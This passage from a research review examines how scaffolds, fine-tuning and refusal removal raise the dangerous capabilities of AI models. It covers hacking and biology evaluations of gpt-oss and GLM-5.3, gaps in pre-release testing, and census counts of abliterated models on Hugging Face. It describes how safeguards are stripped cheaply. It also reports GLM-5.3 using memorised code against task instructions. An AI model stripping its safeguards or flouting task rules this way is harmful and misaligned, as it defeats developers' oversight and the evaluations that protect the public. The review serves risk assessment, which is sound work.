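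Most of the gains exceeded 5, and many exceeded 20. Where an enhancement needed fine-tuning, this typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost. The enhancements in the first three rows leave the model unchanged and have no upfront cost, but they make each answer more expensive. This added expense is trivial for somebody who wants a single dangerous answer, though serious for a company with millions of users.

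The unit works badly for the most important scaffolds. A bare model can't browse the web or run code however large it is, so there is no C′ to estimate for tasks that require this. The gain can also be huge because extra training compute barely improves a particular score. In one case a fitted trend gave a gain of 1,200,000, and Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates were implausibly high. The 2023 figures also don't describe current models. For example, many models now reason step by step without being asked, so asking them to do so must add less than it did.

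### One model, several scaffolds

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, give the best-known comparison. They ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software projects. With their simple scaffold, which provided two shells and a file editor and stopped after 50 messages, the model solved about 33% of the problems. It solved 62.2% with the best scaffold on the public leaderboard known to use the same model.

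They describe these as low and high elicitation, meaning how much effort went into getting the best performance out of the model. The comparison wasn't controlled, because the leading scaffolds typically used more computing per problem and had instructions written for this particular test, such as separate prompts for finding the fault and for writing tests. The 29 points therefore show what a lot of work on one known kind of task can achieve, which is close to the situation of an attacker with a specific aim.

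For Cybench, a test of computer-security skills, Pimpale and colleagues forecast a smaller gap, with scores of 55% under low elicitation and 66% under high elicitation by January 2026. They thought the gap was smaller probably because far fewer people had tried to improve scaffolds for Cybench.

In a more controlled experiment, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistant work such as browsing the web and reading files. The first scaffold was a plain loop, the second had the model write a full plan before acting, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. On the harder questions, the gap between a model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds was 6 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 14 for Claude Opus 4.7, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20 for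 Claude Haiku 4.5.

A software fault spoiled many of the Claude models' runs in the two structured scaffolds. Excluding those runs raised the gap to 22 points for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. Starace predicted before collecting data that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, gained the most from the structured scaffolds on the harder questions.

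There are good reasons not to rely on the 28-point figure. The plain loop used a different browsing tool from the other two scaffolds, which may explain some of the difference. Starace also ran every model with reasoning mode off to save money, and a model that reasons at length might do much of the planning without a scaffold. Finally, the gap between the best and worst of three scores can't be negative, so chance alone will produce a small gap even if the scaffolds are equally good.

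A scaffold can also hold a model back. On the task that Rank and colleagues set, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% in OpenAI's own scaffold but only 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source one. The second score is barely above the 7.5% that the small models got with no training. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17% in both, though the OpenCode figures for both models come from single runs. A likely reason for GPT-5.1 Codex Max's drop is that models adapt to the scaffold they are trained in. *DCAS* (2026) reports that every fine-tuned model in its experiments did worse in at least one scaffold it had not trained with. An evaluator who picks an unsuitable scaffold could therefore mistake a capable model for a weak one.

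### Scaffolds written by other models

Building a good scaffold used to take a skilled engineer, but models can now do it. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (August 2026), Qian, Zhao and colleagues asked various models to write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, which had to answer questions about what people in short stories believe and want. Each model writing a scaffold saw 195 sample questions with answers and could test its scaffold on them before submitting it for the full test of 3,900 questions.

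| Model and scaffold | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no scaffold | 0.488 |
| GPT-5.4, no scaffold | 0.619 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, scaffolds it wrote for itself | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, average of all 57 scaffolds | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, best scaffold (written by GPT-5.5) | 0.912 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, scaffold designed by people | 0.939 |

All 57 scaffolds improved the small model's performance, on average raising it well above that of the larger model in the same family. The small model even outperformed GPT-5.4 when using scaffolds it had made itself, so the gain doesn't depend entirely on help from a stronger model. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because GPT-5.4 ran without a scaffold.

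The scaffolds helped mainly by doing work the model would otherwise have done. On one of the four sets of questions, the builders noticed that the answer followed from whether a character had seen something change. They wrote ordinary code to apply this rule, and the best scaffolds scored 100%. All 57 scaffolds also forced the answers into the right format, so the model did not lose marks for formatting errors. The gains were smaller where the questions followed no simple rule. These results may not carry over to open-ended work in which no rule gives the answer.

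Qian and colleagues also tried some of the builders on a stronger target, Gemini 3.5 Flash. It gained 11 points on average, compared with 26 for GPT-5.4-mini, and got slightly worse on two sets of questions it already answered well.

Models can also improve a scaffold by trial and error. *Harness-Zero* (2026) reports an average score of 68.6% with a minimal scaffold, 78.1% with a scaffold improved this way, and 81.1% when a second copy of the same model supervised the work using lessons from the improved scaffold.

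However, higher scores do not always mean that an agent can solve harder problems. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) describes an improved scaffold that helped the agent succeed more often on the first attempt but left it less able to solve the harder problems. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) cites a finding that automatically improved scaffolds do not reliably beat repeated sampling when both have the same budget. Someone who can check answers and make many attempts may therefore gain little from a better scaffold.

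### Hacking agents on a small budget

Attackers can often check whether an attempt succeeded, because a break-in either works or fails. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker could improve an existing agent for very little money. They tested an agent using a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 36 puzzles from a computer-security contest for high-school students. On average, it solved 58% in a single attempt. With eight hours of computing on an H100 chip, costing less than $36, they raised its success rate to above 80%, a relative increase of more than 40%, without using a stronger model or human advice.

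One of the five methods they tried involved further training. The most effective left the weights alone, as did three of the others.

The higher figure counts a puzzle as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, while the 58% is for one attempt. This comparison is reasonable for an attacker who has a private copy of a program and can try as often as he likes, but it overstates the gain against a live system that locks an account after a few wrong passwords. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend assessing the two situations separately. The puzzles were also much easier than real intrusions, so the result shows how cheaply an agent can improve but does not measure how dangerous this one was.

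### Do scaffolds still matter?

Each generation of models needs less help than the last, and some researchers think elaborate scaffolds are becoming pointless. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for this view. It used MLE-bench, a collection of past machine-learning competitions in which an agent can earn medals, as human entrants did. The experiments kept the model, hardware and time limit the same and added features of published scaffolds one at a time.

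Letting the model run commands and edit files, instead of only answering prompts, had by far the largest effect. Adding helper agents, parallel copies or messages between the copies to a single long session of this kind did not significantly improve the results. With GLM-5.2, an earlier model in the same series as GLM-5.3, the plain session won medals in 62.5% of the competitions, while the best of the specialised scaffolds won them in 47.1%. But the plain session cost about $12 in tokens, compared with $2 for one rival scaffold, because it sent the model the whole record at every turn.

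Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that developers now train models to work as coding agents, and that this training replaces much of what designers used to build into scaffolds. Some of their results fit this explanation. A smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, did slightly better on average with one of the specialised scaffolds, though the difference may be due to chance. But they trained no models to test this explanation, so it is a hypothesis. Some of their estimates were also too imprecise to rule out modest benefits from scaffolding.

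Tests of software repair had similar results. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared OpenCode with a minimal scaffold and found that OpenCode's advantage generally shrank as models improved. The strongest DeepSeek model scored 34.3 with OpenCode and 33.7 with the minimal scaffold. An early DeepSeek model also gained little, while those in between gained more. Apparently a model has to be good enough to use a scaffold before it can benefit from one, and may need it less as it improves further.

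*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that scores in different scaffolds ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The Opus range is narrower partly because a model that already solves three-quarters of the problems has less room to improve. Going from the worst scaffold to the best removed about 20% of GPT-4o's failures and about 16% of Opus's. By this measure, the benefit was only slightly smaller for Opus, although the Opus figures combine two versions of the model. The survey also reports that Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in a minimal scaffold. That model came out in November 2025, a date for which Pimpale and colleagues had forecast only about 54% with simple scaffolds.

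Other studies find that the gains remain or even grow. In the GAIA experiment, the strongest Claude model benefited most on hard questions. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison of ten models in which the gains shrank on software repair but grew on open-ended work in a code repository.

In October 2026, Rodionov's *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* tested GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6-sol on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. Rodionov changed one instruction in a general-purpose agent to encourage it to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A simple program then sent it a reminder of the goal and an instruction to continue. Scores rose by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points. A scaffold built specially for these games still did better, but the general agent closed 34% to 60% of the gap when Rodionov had the program restart each lost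 game instead of leaving this to the model. The model could already restart games but had not used that ability well. These gains came with higher token use, so some of them may reflect extra computing. The changed instruction also had no clear effect on a separate test of command-line work.

Theory also gives a reason to expect that training will not absorb every benefit of scaffolding. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) consider the problem of finding a route through a network, such as a city of one-way streets. Even if a model can only determine whether one junction leads directly to another, a short program can use it to find out whether any route crosses the city. The program keeps a list of the junctions reached so far and uses the model to check where each one leads. Each check is easy, but the number of checks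 grows with the city, whereas a model does a fixed amount of work for each token it writes. Assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, Gai and colleagues prove that a model with a fixed number of layers cannot solve all such problems if it answers at once or after very brief reasoning, however much it is trained.

They then looked for the same effect in practice. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, called 85 times by a scaffold, solved 43.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems. When they trained the same model on records of the scaffold's work and let it answer alone, it levelled off at about 36%. A model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap, and so did longer reasoning in simpler experiments on arithmetic. Leading models are far larger and often reason at great length, so the theorem does not directly limit them. But it explains how a scaffold can help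 a model solve problems it could not solve alone, even when the scaffold contains no knowledge of the subject.

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies use different baselines. The plain session that did well on MLE-bench is itself a scaffold, with a shell, files and a way to run jobs in the background. Brilliantov and colleagues found that a strong model needs little more than this for a type of work that developers train it to do. The remaining gains from more elaborate scaffolds appear mostly on less familiar tasks, such as Rodionov's games. On familiar work, the advantage of elaborate scaffolds over simple ones seems to be shrinking. Giving a bare model tools still makes a large difference, and an outsider can do that with free software.

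*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a study in which the choice of scaffold changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40 but had little effect on the success rate. Because tokens cost money, the choice of scaffold affects how many targets an attacker with a fixed budget can try.

### What tests before release can miss

Developers test a model for dangerous abilities with a particular scaffold and a limited number of attempts, so the result shows what the model can do under those conditions. Models that fail a task without tools often succeed when someone sets them up better. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a review of how researchers report such tests, notes that the evaluation groups Apollo Research and METR and the UK AI Security Institute have all drawn attention to this problem.

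The number of attempts alone can make a large difference to a model's score. Wei and colleagues report that, in published security tests, OpenAI scored o3 and o4-mini on 12 attempts at each task, and Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 30. Neither developer let the model revise its own prompts or scaffold between attempts. If a model succeeds at a task once in 50 attempts on average, and each attempt is independent, a tester who makes 12 attempts has only a 22% chance of seeing it succeed, while an attacker who makes 200 has a 98% chance. Wei and colleagues recommend raising the number of attempts until the score stops improving.

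Good elicitation also takes skilled work. Starace notes that METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time adjusting scaffolds for two of the models in one study, and less on the others. METR treats its published results as reasonable lower bounds. An outsider who cares about one narrow task may spend longer on it than a tester who must cover dozens.

Even a thorough test can become outdated, because scaffolds keep improving after a model is released. Newer models can also write scaffolds for older ones, as GPT-5.5 did for GPT-5.4-mini. An open-weight model could therefore become more dangerous years after its release without anyone changing its weights. The developer of a closed model can at least repeat the tests when better scaffolds appear and act on the results.

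Developers, however, have the advantage of knowing their models well and being able to train them in the scaffolds they sell. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that developers' scores for their own models consistently exceed the best open-source results, by 2 to 4% for recent Claude and Gemini models. A scaffold also usually adds little specialist knowledge, so a developer that makes a serious effort should be able to find much of what outsiders could draw out with the methods available at the time. The developer is more likely to miss abilities that depend on an outsider's specialised tools or on methods not yet invented.

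Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best available enhancements and then adding a safety buffer, so that protective measures begin before a model becomes dangerous. They cite a 2023 Anthropic policy that counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a danger threshold as reached if it passed half of the tasks. It is hard to know how large the buffer should be, because the measured gains vary and none comes from a test of the abilities that a developer would most want to rule out. Gains range from nothing to nearly 30 percentage points on tests of software repair and assistant work, and an unusually good scaffold nearly doubled GPT-5.4-mini's score on questions about beliefs.

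## Tests of what modified and downloadable models can do

Removing a model's refusals makes it more willing to help with a dangerous task, but not necessarily better at it. The most direct evidence on ability comes from a study in which OpenAI tried to make one of its open-weight models as dangerous as possible, and from hacking tests that governments and companies ran on newer models in 2026. In biology, OpenAI's model improved mostly because it stopped refusing and could search the web. In hacking, the models seldom refused to begin with, but they lacked skill. OpenAI's extra training barely improved that skill, while extra training by a Chinese developer did improve it.

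### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model as a capable attacker might. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They used the same reinforcement learning system OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

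The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking.

Wallace and colleagues trained the biology version to answer specialist questions using a web browser. Its scores rose substantially on many tests, and they attributed most of the improvement to the browser and to the model no longer refusing to answer. On written questions about creating a biological threat, for example, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified one did better than human experts, who scored about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that.

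OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with a version of o3, its closed model, that did not refuse requests. The modified gpt-oss scored one point higher on a test of practical know-how and lower on OpenAI's three other biology tests. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

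The modified gpt-oss generally outscored other open-weight models, though often narrowly. In the SecureBio tests, it beat a version of DeepSeek R1 with web access by about 3 to 5 points. The researchers hadn't fine-tuned the competing models, and the same effort on DeepSeek's model might have raised its scores to a similar level. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the existing danger.

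Training for hacking achieved much less. The researchers trained the model on 264 puzzles from security contests, but its score on new professional-level puzzles rose only slightly, within the margin of error. o3 scored at least as well as the trained model on every test. In five simulated networks, none of the models completed an attack without hints. The researchers also tried having the model imitate successful solutions or choose among several possible next steps, but none of these methods added more than four percentage points.

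Wallace and colleagues attribute the difference between the two subjects to what the model lacked before the extra training. It had never refused in the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising ideas too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively as a general agent, and training it on a few hundred security puzzles did not correct these habits.

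An attacker could also try repeatedly. The researchers estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. Making that many attempts is practical mainly against a private copy of a program, where nobody notices the failures.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the modified model did not reach High in biology, chemistry or hacking. Wallace and colleagues say that their findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights. OpenAI was judging its own product, but its method was stricter than that of most developers, who tested only the version they released.

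The attack in the study may not have been the worst possible one. The researchers list small training sets and simple scaffolds among its weaknesses, and they did not try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. The study also helps explain why filtering seemed ineffective on gpt-oss, which did as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that filtering. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets only by about half, which is a weak test of filtering because the model can still learn from what remains.

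### What later training added to GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is a very different example of how much training after pretraining can add. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released two months earlier, and that Z.ai credits all of the improvement to more reinforcement learning and artificial training environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that part of this training was practice at finding security flaws.

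Japan's AI Safety Institute tested both models on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model must write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a program runs it to measure how much control it gains. The top score, 16, is for an exploit that lets an attacker run any code. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported the results in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

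| Model | Average score out of 16 | Flaws on which it reached the top level | Flaws on which it reached one of the top three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 5.22 | 1 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 | 31 |

The two GLM models share a base and were tested on the same tasks under the same conditions, so the difference in their results is good evidence that later training can greatly increase hacking ability. Running all 41 tasks with GLM-5.3 cost an estimated $679.

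The institute's first test understated GLM-5.3's ability. The model scored only 0.61, below GLM-5.2's 2.80, because it never submitted code for scoring on 32 of the 41 flaws. The institute then changed three settings in the scaffold, mainly so that the model had access to its own earlier reasoning, and the score rose more than thirteenfold. The institute could not tell which setting mattered most.

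Z.ai's training may have worked much better than OpenAI's because it also seems to have improved the model's general abilities. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 did 50% better than GLM-5.2 on its internal programming test. If hacking agents fail mostly because they are poor agents in general, as Wallace and colleagues found, broad training of this kind should help more than training on a few hundred puzzles. This explanation is partly a guess, because the OpenAI and Z.ai models differ in size and age, and Z.ai has not released a version trained only on security tasks.

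Z.ai, however, was the original developer and did this training with its own engineers, computers and training environments, so the result is a rough upper bound on what most outsiders could have done with GLM-5.2. A small criminal group probably could not have matched it, though another AI company or a state might have. Outsiders can now download GLM-5.3 and start from there instead.

### The two-week delay

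Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said this was, as far as they knew, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying weights on safety grounds. The same source reports that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks.

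Only the refusals are part of the weights that people download, and Anthropic removed them in an experiment for a few thousand dollars. The delay therefore mainly gave defenders some time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the delay with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register before using the models that are best at hacking.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. From April 2026, Anthropic limited it to trusted partners, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Fasano and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 has a similar ability, which would mean that defenders had a head start of about four months.

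### Why the scores differ

Several groups tested GLM-5.3 on hacking, and their figures look inconsistent until one sees what each group counted.

| Tester | Task | What counts | GLM-5.3's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Building exploits | Full exploits only | 50 out of 410 (Mythos Preview: 56) |
| CAISI | ExploitBench | Partial success, best of three attempts | About 9.8 out of 16 |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench | Partial success | About 8.7 out of 16 |
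| Japan's AI Safety Institute | ExploitBench | Partial success, one attempt | 8.34 out of 16 |
| Irregular | Attacks with several stages | Completed at least once | 3 out of 13 |

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking in its assessment of 17 September. GLM-5.3's higher ExploitBench score may be partly due to extra attempts.

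Anthropic's figure looks low because the test gives no credit for a nearly finished exploit. The comparison with Mythos Preview is more informative than the percentage itself. The two models succeeded 12% and 14% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance if the attempts were independent. Similar results on this test don't show that the models are equally capable of a full attack, which involves more than writing exploits.

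Irregular, a security company, tests more of the attack, using scenarios based on real incidents. The model has to choose a route into a network, carry out steps that depend on each other and recover when one fails. Errors compound, so a model that completes each of ten stages 80% of the time will finish all ten only 11% of the time. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks and completed three scenarios, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In those three, it moved between machines, repaired its own scripts and extracted the target data.

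### How far open-weight models trail

Testers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model whose scores best match those of a new open-weight model, then counting the months between their releases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in July 2026 for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

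The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, on which GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The longer figure comes mainly from "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this network as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer networks than tasks. A full-length attempt on the network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model.

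CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model's hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2's overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

Neither institute had yet tested an open-weight model that could match the closed models of April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had shown some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. In a joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. Four publicly released closed models had also completed it, the most reliable in six or seven attempts out of ten. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 was never able to run arbitrary code, which the best closed models did for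 about 20 of the 41 flaws.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. If Anthropic's exploit counts are a fair guide, it trailed Mythos Preview by about four months. Irregular's results are consistent with a longer lag, because the company first saw this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, eight months before GLM-5.3. Each estimate rests on one tester's tasks, but together they suggest the lag did not grow much after the jumps in April.

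AISI had warned in July that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. Even if open-weight models stay four months behind closed models, the difference in ability can grow if closed models improve faster than they once did.

### Safeguards, defenders and memory

CAISI measured the hacking ability of US closed models with the filters around them switched off. This is the right way to compare ability, but ordinary customers can't use those versions. A criminal may find a downloadable model that does the work more useful than a better closed model that blocks his requests, so the number of months by which downloadable models lag behind closed ones overstates how long defenders are protected.

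CAISI tested the models with their trained refusals intact, rather than abliterated copies. This probably made little difference for hacking. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for an exploit without mentioning a victim. An attacker who describes his work neutrally may therefore not need an abliterated copy.

Real targets would be harder to attack than most of the test ones. The Last Ones has nobody watching for intruders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route that its designers deliberately included. ExploitBench runs V8 by itself, whereas a real browser confines it in a sandbox that an attacker would also have to escape. The V8 flaws are also public, so a model's training data may include descriptions of them or even working exploits.

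Irregular found direct evidence that GLM-5.3 relied on memory in a separate test, where it had to find flaws that researchers had inserted into open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on a remembered version of the code, which could reveal what had changed. It often did this even when the instructions forbade it. Its score is therefore a poor guide to how well it would do on private software it had never seen. But an attacker's copy of the model would have the same advantage against the many real systems that run open-source code.

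Other weaknesses in the tests make the models look less capable than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Such errors can be large, as with Japan's first score for GLM-5.3.

### Biology

Recent evidence on biology is much thinner. In July 2026, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on sensitive biological questions. The model answered more often and in more detail than the US models did with their safeguards on, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so the test doesn't measure the model's ability in biology.

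OpenAI's study tested ability, but it used models from 2025, so its reassuring comparison with o3 may no longer apply to the best downloadable models. In July 2025, OpenAI was already treating another closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. GLM-5.2 is close in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which came out five months after ChatGPT Agent. General ability is only a rough guide to ability in biology, particularly if a developer has filtered the training data, so GLM-5.2 may still fall short of High. Finding out would require a test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, with refusals removed, a browser attached and experts' scores for comparison.

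## What has been observed in use: modified models in circulation and reported attacks

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", all terms for a model whose safeguards someone has removed. The figure comes from *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer. Many people outside research laboratories are evidently modifying models this way. It is harder to find out what they do with the modified models, and harder still to connect one to a particular crime.

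### Counting modified models

Three studies have counted such models on Hugging Face in more detail. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) started with about 1,200 models known to lack safeguards and traced which others came from the same models or training data. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched names, tags and descriptions for words such as "uncensored". *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), a study by 10a Labs, also searched for keywords, then used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results.

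| Count | Date | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | To March 2025 | Models without working safeguards | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Model pages that match the keywords | 8,608 |
| Garcia and colleagues | January 2024 to March 2026 | Modified models, copies, mixtures of models and harmful datasets | 12,360 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with one of the three tags | Over 6,500 |

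The totals rise and fall because the studies use different definitions, so they do not show a trend. Sokhansanj's keywords include "roleplay", which can describe a model that still refuses harmful requests. Lin and colleagues counted any model without safeguards, even if nobody had removed them. Their ten most downloaded models include three that the French company Mistral released itself and four older base models, which together account for about 73 million downloads, or roughly 40% of all downloads in their study.

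Most of the entries are also copies. Garcia and colleagues found 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 compressed versions of them. Compression stores each weight less precisely so the model fits on an ordinary computer. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed versions, mostly from other people's models.

The number of new models has nevertheless grown quickly, from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025 by Lin and colleagues' definition. Sokhansanj saw growth slow in mid-2025, which he linked to a shortage of notable new models to modify. Growth sped up again after the November 2025 release of Heretic, a free program that reduces abliteration to a single command. According to Garcia and colleagues, people published about 89 original modified models per month before the release and about 338 per month afterwards.

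The labels on these models are mostly accurate. Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models on 50 unsafe requests, and they complied with 80% on average, while unmodified models complied with 19%. But the modified models are usually small. The most common size in his data was about 8 billion parameters, which a good gaming computer can run. The typical modified model is therefore much weaker than GLM-5.3.

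### From downloads to harm

By September 2025, people had downloaded the models on Sokhansanj's list about 43 million times. By comparison, one popular unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38 million downloads. The modified models made up less than half a per cent of everything on Hugging Face.

Downloads are also a poor measure of users. Someone who rents a new machine each week may download the same model each time, while a company can download a model once and offer it to thousands of customers through its website. Hugging Face does not publish the number of separate users, so nobody outside Hugging Face can correct for this.

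The models' descriptions give some idea of what people want from them. In the study by Lin and colleagues, about 30% advertised sexual role-play and fewer than 4% advertised offensive hacking. But the makers write these descriptions themselves, and a general-purpose model without refusals will help with hacking whether or not its description mentions it.

Garcia and colleagues also studied 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend modified models. They classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking or fraud. Only nine were dedicated malware generators. GPT-5 classified the models, and the researchers did not check a sample of its classifications by hand. Few of the programs seem to be popular. The 1,643 programs had about 11,600 stars (user bookmarks) in total, an average of seven each.

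The growth of these programs does not closely follow the supply of models. Developers published about 30 of them a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025, but the rise began before Heretic existed and coincided with improvements to Ollama, a service that makes it easy to download a model and connect it to other software. A model that nobody has packaged conveniently adds to the count of models but does not reach many users.

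None of the censuses measures how many users try to hurt someone, how often the model's help works, or how many of those users would have succeeded without it, all of which would be needed to estimate harm from these numbers. A single model used by a competent fraud gang could do more damage than ten thousand role-play models. Some criminals do not need a modified model at all. Lin and colleagues cite reports that WormGPT and EscapeGPT, two services sold on underground forums, ran on GPT-J, a 2021 base model that had never had safety training.

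Their search of three such forums found direct evidence of criminal interest. There were 32 listings related to uncensored models, mostly about erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking, and experienced members were teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for the paid services. But 32 is a small number, and the posts don't show whether anyone carried out an attack.

### What Hugging Face removes

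Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker points out that it is unclear whether this covers a model modified only to stop it refusing requests, since its maker may not have designed it for any of those purposes.

Hugging Face's decisions do not clarify which modified models it allows. In early October 2026, it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same developer's other abliterated version of GLM-5.3 stayed up, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Another developer's version, described as built for offensive security and tested on writing working ransomware, also stayed up. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. Lin and colleagues report that the company acts on complaints instead of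 screening models before publication, and that only 16.5% of the models they found carried its warning label for adult or sensitive content.

Copies of a model survive the removal of the original, so Garcia and colleagues suggest that acting against the few accounts that make most of the copies would reduce availability more than removing originals. That may be true for a while, but anyone can repeat the compression, and Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models had already spread to at least one of five other hosting sites.

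Makers of modified models argue that a model's failure to refuse harms nobody. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that abliteration "turns a model into an answering machine", and he calls safety training censorship. He also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the same reporting. The advertised uses don't fit that claim well, because sexual role-play is so common among them, though most of those uses are not criminal either.

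Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate software flaws and that a determined criminal could remove the safeguards without help. But he objects to giving everyone models with the safeguards already removed. Catherine Flick, a professor who studies the ethics of technology, thinks the benefits do not justify the risk, particularly since nobody can withdraw a model after release. Andrew Arditi, whose work on the refusal direction made abliteration possible, feels "a bit torn" and wants researchers to find ways to customise models without removing nearly every restriction.

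Woodward's distinction matters more for some users than others. A hosted copy of a small model saves a technically confident person only a few minutes. Hosted copies are much more useful to people who have never used a command line and to anyone who wants a model as expensive to modify as GLM-5.3.

### Paid access

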